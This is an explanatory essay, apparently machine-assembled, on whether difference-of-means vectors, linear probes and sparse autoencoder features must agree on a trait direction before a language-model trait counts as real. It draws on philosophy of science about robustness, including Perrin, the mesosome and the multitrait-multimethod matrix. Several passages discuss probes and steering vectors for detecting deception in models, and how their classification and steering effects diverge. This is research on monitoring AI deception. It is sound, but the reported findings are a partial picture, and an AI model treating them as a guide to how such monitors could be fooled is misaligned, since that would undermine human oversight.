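# Whether independent methods must find the same trait direction before a language model's trait counts as real

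## Three ways to find a trait direction inside a language model

People often describe language models as having traits, or lasting dispositions. They call one chatbot honest and another sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and gives way to their opinions. Some interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, try to find out whether anything in a model's internal computation corresponds to such a word. The usual candidate is a direction, which is a vector considered without its length, in the space of numbers that the model computes while it processes text. Researchers use these vectors to monitor models for deception and to steer models away from it, so it matters whether a vector is labeled correctly.

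Suppose three researchers look for politeness in the same model. One subtracts the model's average activation on rude sentences from its average on polite ones, another trains a classifier on the activations, and the third picks an entry from a dictionary of internal patterns that an algorithm extracted from unlabelled text. The three resulting vectors are 60, 70 and 80 degrees apart, though each separates polite sentences from rude ones fairly well. Philosophers of science call a result robust when several methods with independent errors detect it, and many of them treat robustness as a reason to believe that the thing detected is real. By that standard, the wide angles seem to count against politeness being a real trait of the model. How strongly they do depends on what each method computes and on what an angle of 70 degrees means in a space of several thousand dimensions.

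### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum, the residual stream. In each layer an attention block computes a vector from the current token and the tokens before it, a feedforward block computes another from the result, and the model adds both to the list:

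$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the running sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Here, an activation is the running sum at one layer for one token, which is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Layers only add to the sum, so layer 5's contribution is still in it at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it.

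The linear representation hypothesis is the still unproven claim that concepts correspond to directions in this space. If it holds for politeness, there is a vector $v$ such that the activations of polite texts lie further along $v$ than those of rude texts, and the projection $v \cdot h$ of an activation $h$ gives a politeness score. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to recover concepts from activations, also covers methods that return a flat region of several dimensions or a curved surface instead of a single line.

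### Difference of means

The researcher who subtracts averages starts by writing sentences in pairs, with the same content and a different manner.

| Polite | Rude |
|---|---|
| Would you mind sending the report by Friday? | Send the report by Friday. |
| Sorry, I think line three may contain a mistake. | Line three is wrong. |
| Thank you for waiting, I'll be with you shortly. | Wait your turn. |

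She runs a few hundred of these through the model, records the activations at one layer, and averages over the tokens of each sentence so that every sentence becomes one point. Then she averages the polite points, averages the rude points, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

This method involves no training or optimisation. The vector is the average polite activation minus the average rude one. The subtraction cancels whatever the two columns share (reports, Fridays, line three) but keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. In the table, the polite sentences are also longer and more hedged, so the vector captures length and hedging as well as politeness. Pairing the sentences helps a researcher control their content but doesn't affect the calculation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that shuffling the pairs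 leaves the vector unchanged.

The choice of opposite matters more. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts. They treat each pair as the unit, arguing that a single label does not specify a direction. Politeness minus rudeness and politeness minus bluntness are different vectors, but both could be called "politeness".

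### Linear probe

The second researcher labels the same points, $y = 1$ for polite and $y = 0$ for rude, and trains a classifier on them. The commonest kind is logistic regression, which computes the probability that a sentence is polite as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An optimiser searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

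The sum falls as the classifier gives more probability to the correct labels, and the last term penalises long weight vectors. The trained $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary between sentences the classifier labels polite and those it labels rude, and researchers use $w$ as the trait direction.

This objective measures only separation, so a probe can put weight on an axis unrelated to politeness if doing so cancels noise on an axis that is related to it. In the textbook case, the weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$, the mean difference corrected for the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes both this variant and the plain mean difference.

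With only a few hundred sentences in 4,096 dimensions, many different boundaries can separate the training examples equally well. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts in the paper, because there were far more dimensions than examples. In that case the loss has no minimum without the penalty, since a longer $w$ always lowers it a little further. The direction therefore depends partly on $\lambda$, which the researcher picks, and on the scaling of the axes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rescaled every axis to the same variance and set $\lambda$ to 10, following an earlier study of deception. Another researcher could defend other settings and would get a somewhat different vector from the same sentences.

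### Sparse autoencoder feature

The third researcher uses a tool that somebody else trained without any thought of politeness. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that takes activations from one layer, gathered over a large quantity of ordinary text, and learns to rebuild them from a few active units. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activation into a much longer list $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of the activation:

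$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the gap between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most of $z$ at zero. One SAE in Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, for Google's Gemma-2-9B, has 16,384 units, with about 408 active at a time. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction. A unit and its column together form an SAE feature.

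The dictionary is learned from unlabelled data and none of its features comes with the label "politeness", so the researcher has to choose one using the labelled sentences from the table. Xie's procedure records which features are among the most active at the last token of prompts that elicit a behaviour, then discards those that are just as prominent on plain prompts. Tyagi and Heimersheim rank features by the difference between their average activity on positive and negative examples.

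The chosen feature can be a surprise. Xie looked for one that would make Gemma answer in lower case. The two units that survived the selection had descriptions unrelated to lower case, yet adding either to the model's activations produced compliant answers in 91 and 92 per cent of cases, against 96 per cent for the mean difference. A concept can also be spread over several units. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared SAE features for sentiment with the direction of a linear probe and found close matches scattered among low-ranked features as well as at the top of the list, which it puts down to feature splitting, the division of one broad concept among several narrower units. For politeness there might be a unit for "please" and another for apologies, and none for politeness as such. Either column would then stand at a wide angle to the mean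 difference without anyone having made a mistake. (A second SAE, trained from another random seed, may not contain the same units either.)

### Cosine similarity and what to compare it with

The standard measure of the angle between two vectors is its cosine:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they are opposite. Angles of 60, 70 and 80 degrees correspond to cosines of 0.50, 0.34 and 0.17.

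These numbers should be compared with the cosine between two random unit vectors, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. To see why, take the first vector as the first axis of the space, so that the cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The second vector's $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each squared coordinate averages $1/d$. At $d = 4{,}096$ the standard deviation is 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations above zero, which is overwhelming evidence that the two vectors are related. But they don't point in nearly the same direction, because the angle between them is 78 degrees and only 4 per cent of the squared length of one lies along the other.

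Random vectors are too easy a comparison because activations do not spread evenly over the space. The activations in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) have 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100. The cosine between random vectors confined to 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.2 is only two standard deviations from zero. This calculation is rough, since real directions do not fill those dimensions evenly either. A fairer baseline is the cosine between the politeness vector and directions for unrelated traits, extracted from the same layer by the same methods.

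*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows why the step is useful. It examines emotion directions in a speech model, building each direction once from half of ten speakers and once from the other half. The two "angry" directions have a cosine of 0.65, only slightly above the 0.60 between "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other. For "happy", the figures are 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with "surprise". Only "sad" is clearly distinct, since its cosine with itself is 0.58 higher than with any other emotion. When all directions are built from the same ten voices, about a third of the measured similarity between emotions comes from the shared voices.

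A method's agreement with itself also limits how closely it can be expected to agree with another method. Scherbakov and colleagues found that two mean-difference vectors from separate sets of eight stories per side had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, while two from separate halves of their full 1,000 stories reached 0.994 or more. If a researcher used eight stories per side, a cosine of 0.4 with someone else's probe is about as high as the method's agreement with itself, so it would be wrong to call it a conflict between methods. With 1,000 stories, the same cosine would be a real discrepancy.

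Different methods sometimes find nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared mean-difference vectors with logistic-regression vectors and found average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in the Qwen model. High dimension alone therefore does not explain the wide angles found in other cases.

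### Steering

A direction that sorts texts well may still play no part in what the model writes. To test for that, researchers add the vector to the activations at one or more layers while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A good politeness vector should make a curt reply courteous when $\alpha$ is positive and a courteous reply curt when $\alpha$ is negative. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) treats politeness as a steering task in both directions, with a corpus of 10,900 samples.

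Vectors from different methods have different lengths, so the same strength $\alpha$ pushes the model by different amounts. Bajwa and Poesio rescaled every vector so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. Pushing too hard ruins the text. Under heavy constant steering with an SAE feature, Xie's model wrote the word "Since" over and over. Studies therefore usually grade fluency as well as the trait, and a comparison between two methods is only fair if each is tested at its best strength.

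### Three senses of agreement

Two methods agree in direction when their vectors have high cosine similarity, in scores when projections onto the two vectors rank the same texts similarly, and in effect when steering with either vector changes the model's behaviour in the same way.

Direction and scores are closer relatives than they look. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a cosine that weights each part of the space by how much the activations vary there:

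$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

When $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations on a set of texts, the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the scores that the two vectors give to those texts. Two directions can have a low plain cosine and still produce almost identical scores, because they differ along axes on which the activations hardly vary. In that study, the weighted cosine predicted how well a truthfulness probe from one domain would work in another with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 would be perfect prediction), against 0.56 for the plain cosine. The opposite can happen with SAE features. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine between two units' decoder columns, the usual comparison, does not show that the units are active on the same tokens, because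 a unit's activity depends on the encoder.

Two directions can also score equally well as classifiers and still affect the model differently. Bajwa and Poesio trained a mean-difference vector and a logistic-regression vector for deception in Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over tokens for both. On held-out texts of the same kind as the training data, each had an AUROC of 1.000 (the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one). They then steered the model with each vector while it processed honest transcripts, and measured how far its yes-or-no verdict on whether the assistant was being deceptive moved. On their scale, 0 is no change and 1 is the whole normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. At a strength of 2, the mean-difference vector moved the verdict by 1.53 and the logistic-regression vector moved it by 0.13. At a strength of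 -2, the logistic-regression vector moved it by 0.37 in the wrong direction.

Both vectors have a perfect AUROC, but they may still order the deceptive texts differently. The measure of effect is also open to question. When the model wrote its own replies to role-play scenarios, a second language model graded them for deception and found little change under any of the vectors. The mean difference therefore had a large effect on the model's verdicts about a transcript but little on its own behavior.

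Vectors can also have similar effects without pointing in similar directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared two kinds of steering vector for making a model treat a codename as a real city, one tuned by an optimiser and one found by plain subtraction. The subtraction vector also performed well in early layers, but its cosine with the tuned vectors was very low, and tuned vectors from different random seeds were not close to each other. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found something similar within a single method. Changing the format of the prompts changed the direction of the mean difference, but on average every version still steered the right way.

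### What the methods share

The mean difference uses labels and optimises nothing, the probe optimises separation, and the SAE optimises reconstruction and uses the labels only at the end. But the three politeness researchers all study one model, often at one layer, with the same sentences and one person's idea of what counts as polite. The choice of layer can also favour one method. Bajwa and Poesio chose theirs by how well the mean difference performed there, and they acknowledge a mild bias towards it. These shared choices affect whether the methods count as independent, and they can make the methods agree for the wrong reason. In the table of sentences above, every polite sentence is longer than its rude counterpart. All three methods could pick up length, and close alignment between their vectors would then be good evidence that the model represents length.

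## Why agreement among independent methods counts as evidence of reality

The usual argument for trusting agreement assumes that the methods do not share a source of error. The three politeness methods would violate this assumption if they all picked up sentence length. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, illustrates the argument with a woman who steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and suppliers. All of them show 300 pounds, far more than she expected. Any of the scales could be faulty, but she has no reason to think that they share a fault, and different faults would hardly ever produce the same wrong number. If she really weighs 300 pounds, her weight explains why all the readings agree. If all the scales had come from one factory, a single design error could have produced the same readings, and she would have learned little from the extra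 ones.

### Levins, Campbell and Wimsatt

Psychologists and biologists reached this argument separately. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring every personality trait by several methods, because a test score reflects the kind of test as well as the trait. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed something similar for mathematical models of animal and plant populations. All such models simplify, so a result may depend on the simplifications. Levins recommended treating one problem with several models that simplify in different ways, on the view that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he called a result that all of them yield a robust theorem.

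The philosopher William Wimsatt combined these ideas in a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012). His procedure is to take several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something, find what stays the same across them, establish the conditions under which it does, and explain the cases in which it doesn't. Ordinary objects pass this test. We see and feel the edges of a table in about the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way.

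Wimsatt trusts robust results because separate routes to the same conclusion are unlikely to all fail. If an argument is a chain of $m$ steps and each step fails with probability $p$, the whole chain holds with probability $(1-p)^m$, which is only 0.35 for ten steps with $p = 0.1$. If $m$ separate routes each fail with probability $p$, they all fail together with probability $p^m$, which is one in a thousand for three routes with the same $p$. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when scientists wrongly presume independence, and he thought such mistakes were hard to detect.

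He also called robustness a criterion for the real. Eronen defends a more careful version in *Robustness and Reality*. He defines something as robust for a scientific community at a given time insofar as its members can detect, measure, derive or produce it, or use it in explanations, in a variety of independent ways. Robustness then comes in degrees and changes as research advances, and it would be odd for reality itself to do so. Eronen therefore treats robustness as a source of justification for believing that something is real, not as a definition of the real.

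His example comes from the cat's retina. In the late 1960s Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from hundreds of nerve cells there and found three that responded slowly and steadily to overall brightness. With one method and three cells, they thought it risky to infer a separate cell type. Decades later, researchers using antibody staining, gene knockouts and several kinds of electrical recording identified a rare class of light-sensitive cells in mammals, to which those three very probably belonged. The cells already existed in the 1960s, but belief in them was not yet justified.

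Eronen also suggests that adding a method with a new type of access raises robustness more than adding another method of a type already in use. The mean difference and the probe both use recorded activations, so steering would be a new type of access.

### Perrin and Avogadro's number

The classic example is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument that molecules exist. Around 1900 some eminent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, regarded atoms and molecules as just a convenient fiction. If molecules exist, a mole of any substance (about 2 grams of hydrogen gas, for instance) contains a definite number of them, called Avogadro's number, $N$. Perrin brought together as many ways of measuring $N$ as he could.

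One way was to count grains. Perrin suspended tiny spheres of gamboge, a yellow resin, in water and counted them under a microscope at different heights. Gravity pulls the grains down while collisions with water molecules keep scattering them upwards, and their number falls off with height $h$ as

$$n(h) = n(0)\, e^{-N m g h / RT}$$

Here $m$ is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the temperature. Perrin could measure everything except $N$, so he could calculate it from his counts. Radioactivity offered another way to find $N$ that shared very little physics with his method. Radium gives off alpha particles, which become helium atoms. Physicists had counted the particles from a known quantity of radium and measured the volume of helium it produced. Together, these two figures give the number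 of atoms in a given volume of gas.

Perrin's book *Les Atomes* (1913) lists thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, from phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases and the blue of the sky. The values lie between about $6 \times 10^{23}$ and $7.5 \times 10^{23}$, and the modern value is $6.022 \times 10^{23}$. Ostwald had already given up his opposition to atomism in 1909, partly because of the experiments on grains in liquids.

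A mistake about the size of the gamboge grains would distort Perrin's estimate of Avogadro's number from grain counts, but not the estimate from helium. The agreement is also strong evidence because unrelated errors might easily have given $10^{20}$ by one method and $10^{26}$ by the other. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, since two careless methods will both return a yes fairly often. A direction in 4,096 dimensions is closer to Perrin's kind of answer, because unrelated errors would rarely produce two vectors with a high cosine similarity.

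### The arithmetic of agreement

The probability that a trait is real depends on how plausible it was beforehand as well as on Wimsatt's product, the probability that every method errs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate traits are real, so that each has a prior probability of 0.1. A method detects 90 per cent of the real traits and wrongly detects 30 per cent of the others. A positive result is then three times as likely for a real trait as for an unreal one. But the method detects 90 real traits and 270 unreal ones, so a trait it detects has only a 0.25 probability of being real.

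If three such methods have independent errors, $100 \times 0.9^3 = 72.9$ real traits and $900 \times 0.3^3 = 24.3$ unreal ones pass all three, so the probability that a passing trait is real rises to 0.75. Each method triples the odds, so the starting odds of 1 to 9 become 27 to 9. Fewer than 3 in 100 unreal traits pass all three methods, but a quarter of the traits that pass are unreal because unreal traits outnumbered real ones 9 to 1 at the start.

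If the three methods share one error, the 270 unreal traits that pass one method also pass the other two, so the probability that a passing trait is real stays at 0.25. For partly independent methods, suppose the three results are copies of a single result in some fraction of cases and independent in the rest.

| Three positive results, prior 0.1 | Probability that the trait is real |
|---|---|
| Errors always independent | 0.75 |
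| Copies of one result in 10 per cent of cases | 0.60 |
| Copies of one result in 50 per cent of cases | 0.36 |
| Always copies of one result | 0.25 |

A small chance of a common error therefore greatly reduces the probability that a candidate is real, and a low prior reduces it even more. If only one candidate in 1,000 were real, three independent detections would raise that probability to just 0.026.

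### What independence requires

Independent errors do not mean unrelated results. A mercury thermometer and a radiation thermometer give strongly correlated readings, as Eronen points out, because both respond to temperature. The calculation needs the results to be unrelated once the truth is fixed:

$$P(R_1, R_2, R_3 \mid H) = P(R_1 \mid H)\,P(R_2 \mid H)\,P(R_3 \mid H)$$

$R_1$ to $R_3$ are the three detections, and $H$ is the hypothesis that the trait is real. The same equation must also hold for not-$H$, which is the more important case. When the trait is absent, a false alarm from one method must not make a false alarm from another more likely.

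This definition doesn't tell scientists how to check whether methods meet it, and philosophers have struggled to explain how they could. Sylvia Culp proposed that independent methods should rest on different background theories. Jacob Stegenga, in a volume edited by Soler and colleagues, objects that theories are too coarse a unit. Epidemiologists count randomised trials and case-control studies (which compare patients with similar people who are not ill) as different kinds of evidence, although the two can rest on the same theories.

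Stegenga prefers to ask whether methods share their doubtful assumptions. The participants in a randomised trial may differ from the people who will eventually take the drug, and a case-control study may have picked its subjects in a biased way. If both find that the drug works, a sceptic has to suppose two separate errors. Stegenga is not satisfied with this test either, because he doubts that there is any general way to tell which assumptions are doubtful. For example, courts worry about the honesty and competence of witnesses, but hardly anyone worries about the honesty and competence of electron microscope operators, who also report what they saw.

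Without a general rule for judging whether methods are independent, a scientist has to know the specific ways each one can go wrong, and may not learn them until late.

### The bacterial mesosome

In the 1950s, electron microscopists began to see folded pockets of membrane inside bacteria. They called the structure the mesosome and proposed several functions for it, including a role in cell division. Laboratories found mesosomes in many species and by several methods, including thin slices of cells, stained preparations, and casts of frozen, fractured cells. Simply counting the methods that agreed would have suggested that mesosomes were real. But many of these methods exposed the cells to chemical fixatives, such as osmium tetroxide, before imaging. In the 1970s and early 1980s, microscopists who froze cells very quickly without first fixing them found few mesosomes or none. Most biologists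 concluded that the chemical treatment had disturbed the membrane and produced the pockets.

Philosophers and historians accept that outcome but dispute the reasoning behind it. Nicolas Rasmussen, a historian of biology, argued in 1993 that the microscopists had not used robustness to decide whether mesosomes were real, and that they would not have been justified in doing so. Culp replied a year later that a more complete reading of the research literature shows that the more robust body of data came to count against the mesosome, and that the microscopists relied on this. Robert Hudson rejected her account in 1999. He thought the microscopists had judged which preparation procedure was reliable and trusted its results, without relying on agreement among methods. In a later book he extended this view to other famous cases of robustness.

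Eronen, citing Culp, describes the mesosome as the classic case of pseudo-robustness and treats Hudson's criticisms as problems for future research to resolve. Culp's and Hudson's views may also be closer than they appear. To discount the early agreement, microscopists had to learn that several techniques shared a chemical treatment and that the treatment could damage membranes. This is knowledge about reliability, as Hudson would say, and it is also needed to judge whether the errors were independent. Without it, nobody can tell whether the calculation's 0.75 or its 0.25 applies, because three positive results look the same in both cases.

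### Ruling out rival explanations

In 2018 the philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed an account of robustness that does not require probabilistic independence. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) illustrates it with the jittering of small grains in water, which the botanist Robert Brown observed in pollen in 1827. Einstein later attributed the motion to random collisions with water molecules. Other explanations included currents in the water, evaporation, and a sexual drive inherent in pollen.

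Examining more pollen would not have distinguished these explanations, since they all predict that pollen will move. Suppose, for illustration, that molecular collisions start with a probability of 0.1, a drive in pollen with 0.6, and currents and evaporation with 0.3 together. An observer then finds that inorganic grains move too. A drive in pollen can't explain that, so its probability falls to 0, and the probability of molecular collisions rises from 0.1 to $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. Other experiments can rule out currents and evaporation in the same way.

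Schupbach states the idea formally with a measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\varepsilon(E,H) = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)}$$

The measure runs from -1 to 1 and is positive when $H$ makes $E$ more likely. A new method is worth adding if, given the earlier results, the favoured hypothesis would strongly explain the method detecting the thing and some remaining rival would strongly explain a failure to detect it. If the method then detects it, the favoured hypothesis must become more probable.

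On this account, if the politeness researchers want to rule out that their vectors capture sentence length, running a fourth algorithm on the same sentences would help little, because the algorithms would be expected to agree even if the vectors captured length. Using new sentences, with polite and rude ones matched for length, would help more, even if the researchers used only one algorithm.

Harris accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brownian motion but doubts that it is adequate in general, and gives two examples about witnesses to a murder. In one, an investigator knows that exactly one person in a room saw the crime, but not which person. Everyone she questions names the same suspect, and she has no reason to suspect collusion. Her confidence that he is guilty should rise, because each answer makes it more likely that the real witness would name him. Schupbach's conditions do not cover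 this case, because the favoured explanation would have to be that everyone she questioned saw the murder and is telling the truth, which she knows is false.

Suppose either everyone in a room saw a murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. After the first answer, the others add no evidence. Schupbach's account gets this case right, since no rival explanation predicts that the second person will answer differently. So ruling out a rival explanation seems to be one good way for agreement to count as evidence, though probably not the only one.

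### Measurements and models

Levins's robust theorems differ from Perrin's measurements in that a modeller can derive them without observing anything. One well-known example concerns predators and their prey. Let $V$ be the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

Prey multiply at rate $r$. Predators die at rate $m$, attack at rate $a$, and turn food into offspring at rate $b$. Setting both populations' rates of change to zero gives the equilibrium numbers $V^* = m/(ab)$ for prey and $P^* = r/a$ for predators. A poison that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so in the model predators become fewer and prey more numerous. Spraying a field with a general pesticide could therefore leave it with more pests. The result also appears in models with other simplifications, and Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman obtained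 it in simulations of individual animals.

Whether such agreement is evidence about real fields is disputed. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that competing models of one system can't be logically independent, since if one is true the others are false, and that their agreement might reflect something the models share instead of something in the world. Weisberg replied in 2006 by treating the robust theorem as a more modest, conditional claim: if predators and prey affect each other in the way that all the models assume, then, other things being equal, a general poison favours the prey. On his view, the support for this conditional comes from earlier confirmation of the modelling framework, not from the agreement itself. *Robustness analysis*, a 2023 survey of the debate by Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, reports a general consensus that robustness across models does not confirm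 a result on its own. It adds that failures can be more useful than successes, because if changing one assumption makes a result disappear, the modeller learns that the result depended on it.

Harris (2021) uses the bathroom scales to explain the difference. The woman's weight causes the readings, but the truth of a conclusion about predators does not cause a set of equations to yield it. If several models with different false assumptions all reach that conclusion, their agreement is therefore still a coincidence even when the conclusion is true. To explain the agreement, one must also suppose that the models are adequate for the purpose and not right by luck. Harris uses the same point against those who extend Schupbach's account to climate models with incompatible assumptions. If a scientist thinks that at most one of two such models can be adequate, she cannot explain their agreement by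 supposing that both are. If she thinks that the difference between them is irrelevant to the result, she expects them to agree anyway, and no rival explanation predicts a disagreement.

Wimsatt described a set of models whose agreement misled people. Group selection is natural selection between whole groups of organisms, and by the late 1970s nearly all the mathematical models of it implied that it would seldom matter in nature. Michael Wade surveyed twelve of these models. Each made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which biased the models against group selection, and five models made all five. In Wade's experiments on flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection over a wide range of conditions.

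Methods for finding trait directions are more like scales than ecological models, because they use activations that the language model actually produced. But like ecological models, they can share an assumption, such as that a trait corresponds to a single line in activation space. Agreement among methods that all rely on this assumption can't show that it's true.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

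Campbell and Fiske (1959) set a requirement that the probability calculation leaves out. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree, which they called convergent validity, and measures of different traits should correlate less strongly, which they called discriminant validity. They checked both with a table of correlations between every combination of trait and method.

Suppose a firm's employees fill in a questionnaire about their own sociability, punctuality and generosity, and their colleagues rate them on the same traits. The correlations below are invented.

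| | Own: sociable | Own: punctual | Own: generous | Colleagues: sociable | Colleagues: punctual | Colleagues: generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own: sociable | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Own: punctual | 0.30 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Own: generous | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.80) | | | |
| Colleagues: sociable | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | (0.88) | | |
| Colleagues: punctual | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.25 | (0.86) | |
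| Colleagues: generous | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.82) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations of each measure with itself when repeated. The lower left block compares the two methods, and its diagonal (0.60, 0.55 and 0.30) shows the correlations between measurements of the same trait by each method. Campbell and Fiske called these the validity values. The other figures in that block are correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The small triangles under the bracketed figures show correlations between different traits measured by the same method, so any similarity there may come from the method.

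Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

- The validity values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
- Each should be higher than the other correlations in its row and column of the block that compares the two methods.
- Each should also be higher than the correlations between that trait and other traits measured by the same method.
- The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever methods are used.

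In the invented table, sociability and punctuality pass but generosity does not. Its validity value of 0.30 is higher than the other figures in its row and column of the lower left block, but lower than the correlation between generosity and sociability within each method, which is 0.45 for employees' answers about themselves and 0.50 for colleagues' ratings. People who come across as friendly probably get credit for being generous. The two traits may also be related in fact, since the correlations among the traits fall in the same order throughout, with sociability and generosity always the closest pair.

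A researcher who had measured only generosity would have seen a modest positive correlation between two methods and counted it as support. Even a validity value of 0.60 would be weak evidence if self-reported generosity correlated just as highly with colleagues' ratings of punctuality, since both methods might then be reflecting how much people like the person. Agreement on one trait doesn't show whether the methods are measuring that trait or something else they have in common. Measuring other traits provides a comparison, as "surprise" did for the "angry" direction in the speech model.

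Wimsatt treated convergent validity as a form of robustness and the effect of a shared method as a failure of independence. Campbell and Fiske found that very few of the traits psychologists had proposed showed much convergent or discriminant validity.

### Conflicting results, and three claims about agreement

The calculations so far assume that the methods agree, but Stegenga objects that in difficult cases they usually don't. His example, in the volume of Soler and colleagues, is whether influenza spreads through the air over long distances or only by close contact. Doctors and nurses tended to favour contact, because outbreaks rarely showed the scattered pattern of airborne diseases and staff seldom caught influenza unless they had cared closely for a patient. As evidence of airborne spread, virologists and occupational health experts cited mathematical models of sneeze droplets, some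 of the animal experiments, and an aeroplane held on the ground for several hours, in which one passenger infected many others. Stegenga knows of no agreed way to combine such different kinds of evidence, and a rule of trusting agreement doesn't help scientists when the methods disagree.

When the methods' error rates can be estimated, a negative result fits into the same calculation as a positive one. If two of the three methods described earlier detect a trait and the third does not, the same pattern will appear for 8.1 real and 56.7 unreal traits among the 1,000 candidates. The probability that the trait is real is then 0.125, hardly more than the prior of 0.1. Suppose instead that the third method detects only half of all real traits and raises a false alarm for one in six unreal ones. A positive result from it is still three times as likely for a real trait as for an unreal one, but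 a negative result is much weaker evidence, and the same pattern gives a probability of 0.375. How much a negative result should count depends on how often the method misses real traits, which scientists often don't know.

Eronen and Stegenga both call agreement among methods sufficient for accepting that something is real, but Eronen means that it justifies a belief to some degree, while Stegenga means that it makes the hypothesis highly probable. Stegenga's version requires a reasonable prior and largely independent errors, as the figure of 0.026 shows. The weaker claim that agreement merely supports a hypothesis is much easier to defend. It requires only that each further positive result be more likely if the thing is real than if it is not, given the earlier results.

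Few of these philosophers hold that nobody should believe in a thing until several methods find it. Eronen and Stegenga both explicitly reject that requirement, and Eronen allows that one extremely reliable method may be enough. A simple calculation supports him. If a single method detected 90 per cent of real traits and raised a false alarm for only 0.9 per cent of the others, one positive result would raise the probability that a trait is real from 0.1 to 0.92, well above what three independent methods of the weaker kind achieve together. Anyone who wants to require agreement for a particular kind of thing would have to argue that no single method for detecting it is nearly that reliable.

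## How far sparse autoencoders agree with themselves and with other methods

Before comparing a method with others, it makes sense to check whether it gives the same result twice. A method can repeat its own mistake, so a consistent result may still be wrong, but a method with inconsistent results will match another method only by luck. The mean difference is consistent when it has enough examples. Separate halves of 1,000 stories gave almost identical vectors. Sparse autoencoders are less consistent, and the way they fail affects how to interpret a wide angle between an SAE feature and any other direction.

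### Two seeds, two dictionaries

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. If the features are facts about the language model, two SAEs that differ only in their seeds should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so the study first had to pair up features from different SAEs. It used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, once on the decoder columns and once on the encoder weights (the vectors that determine when a unit is active). A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

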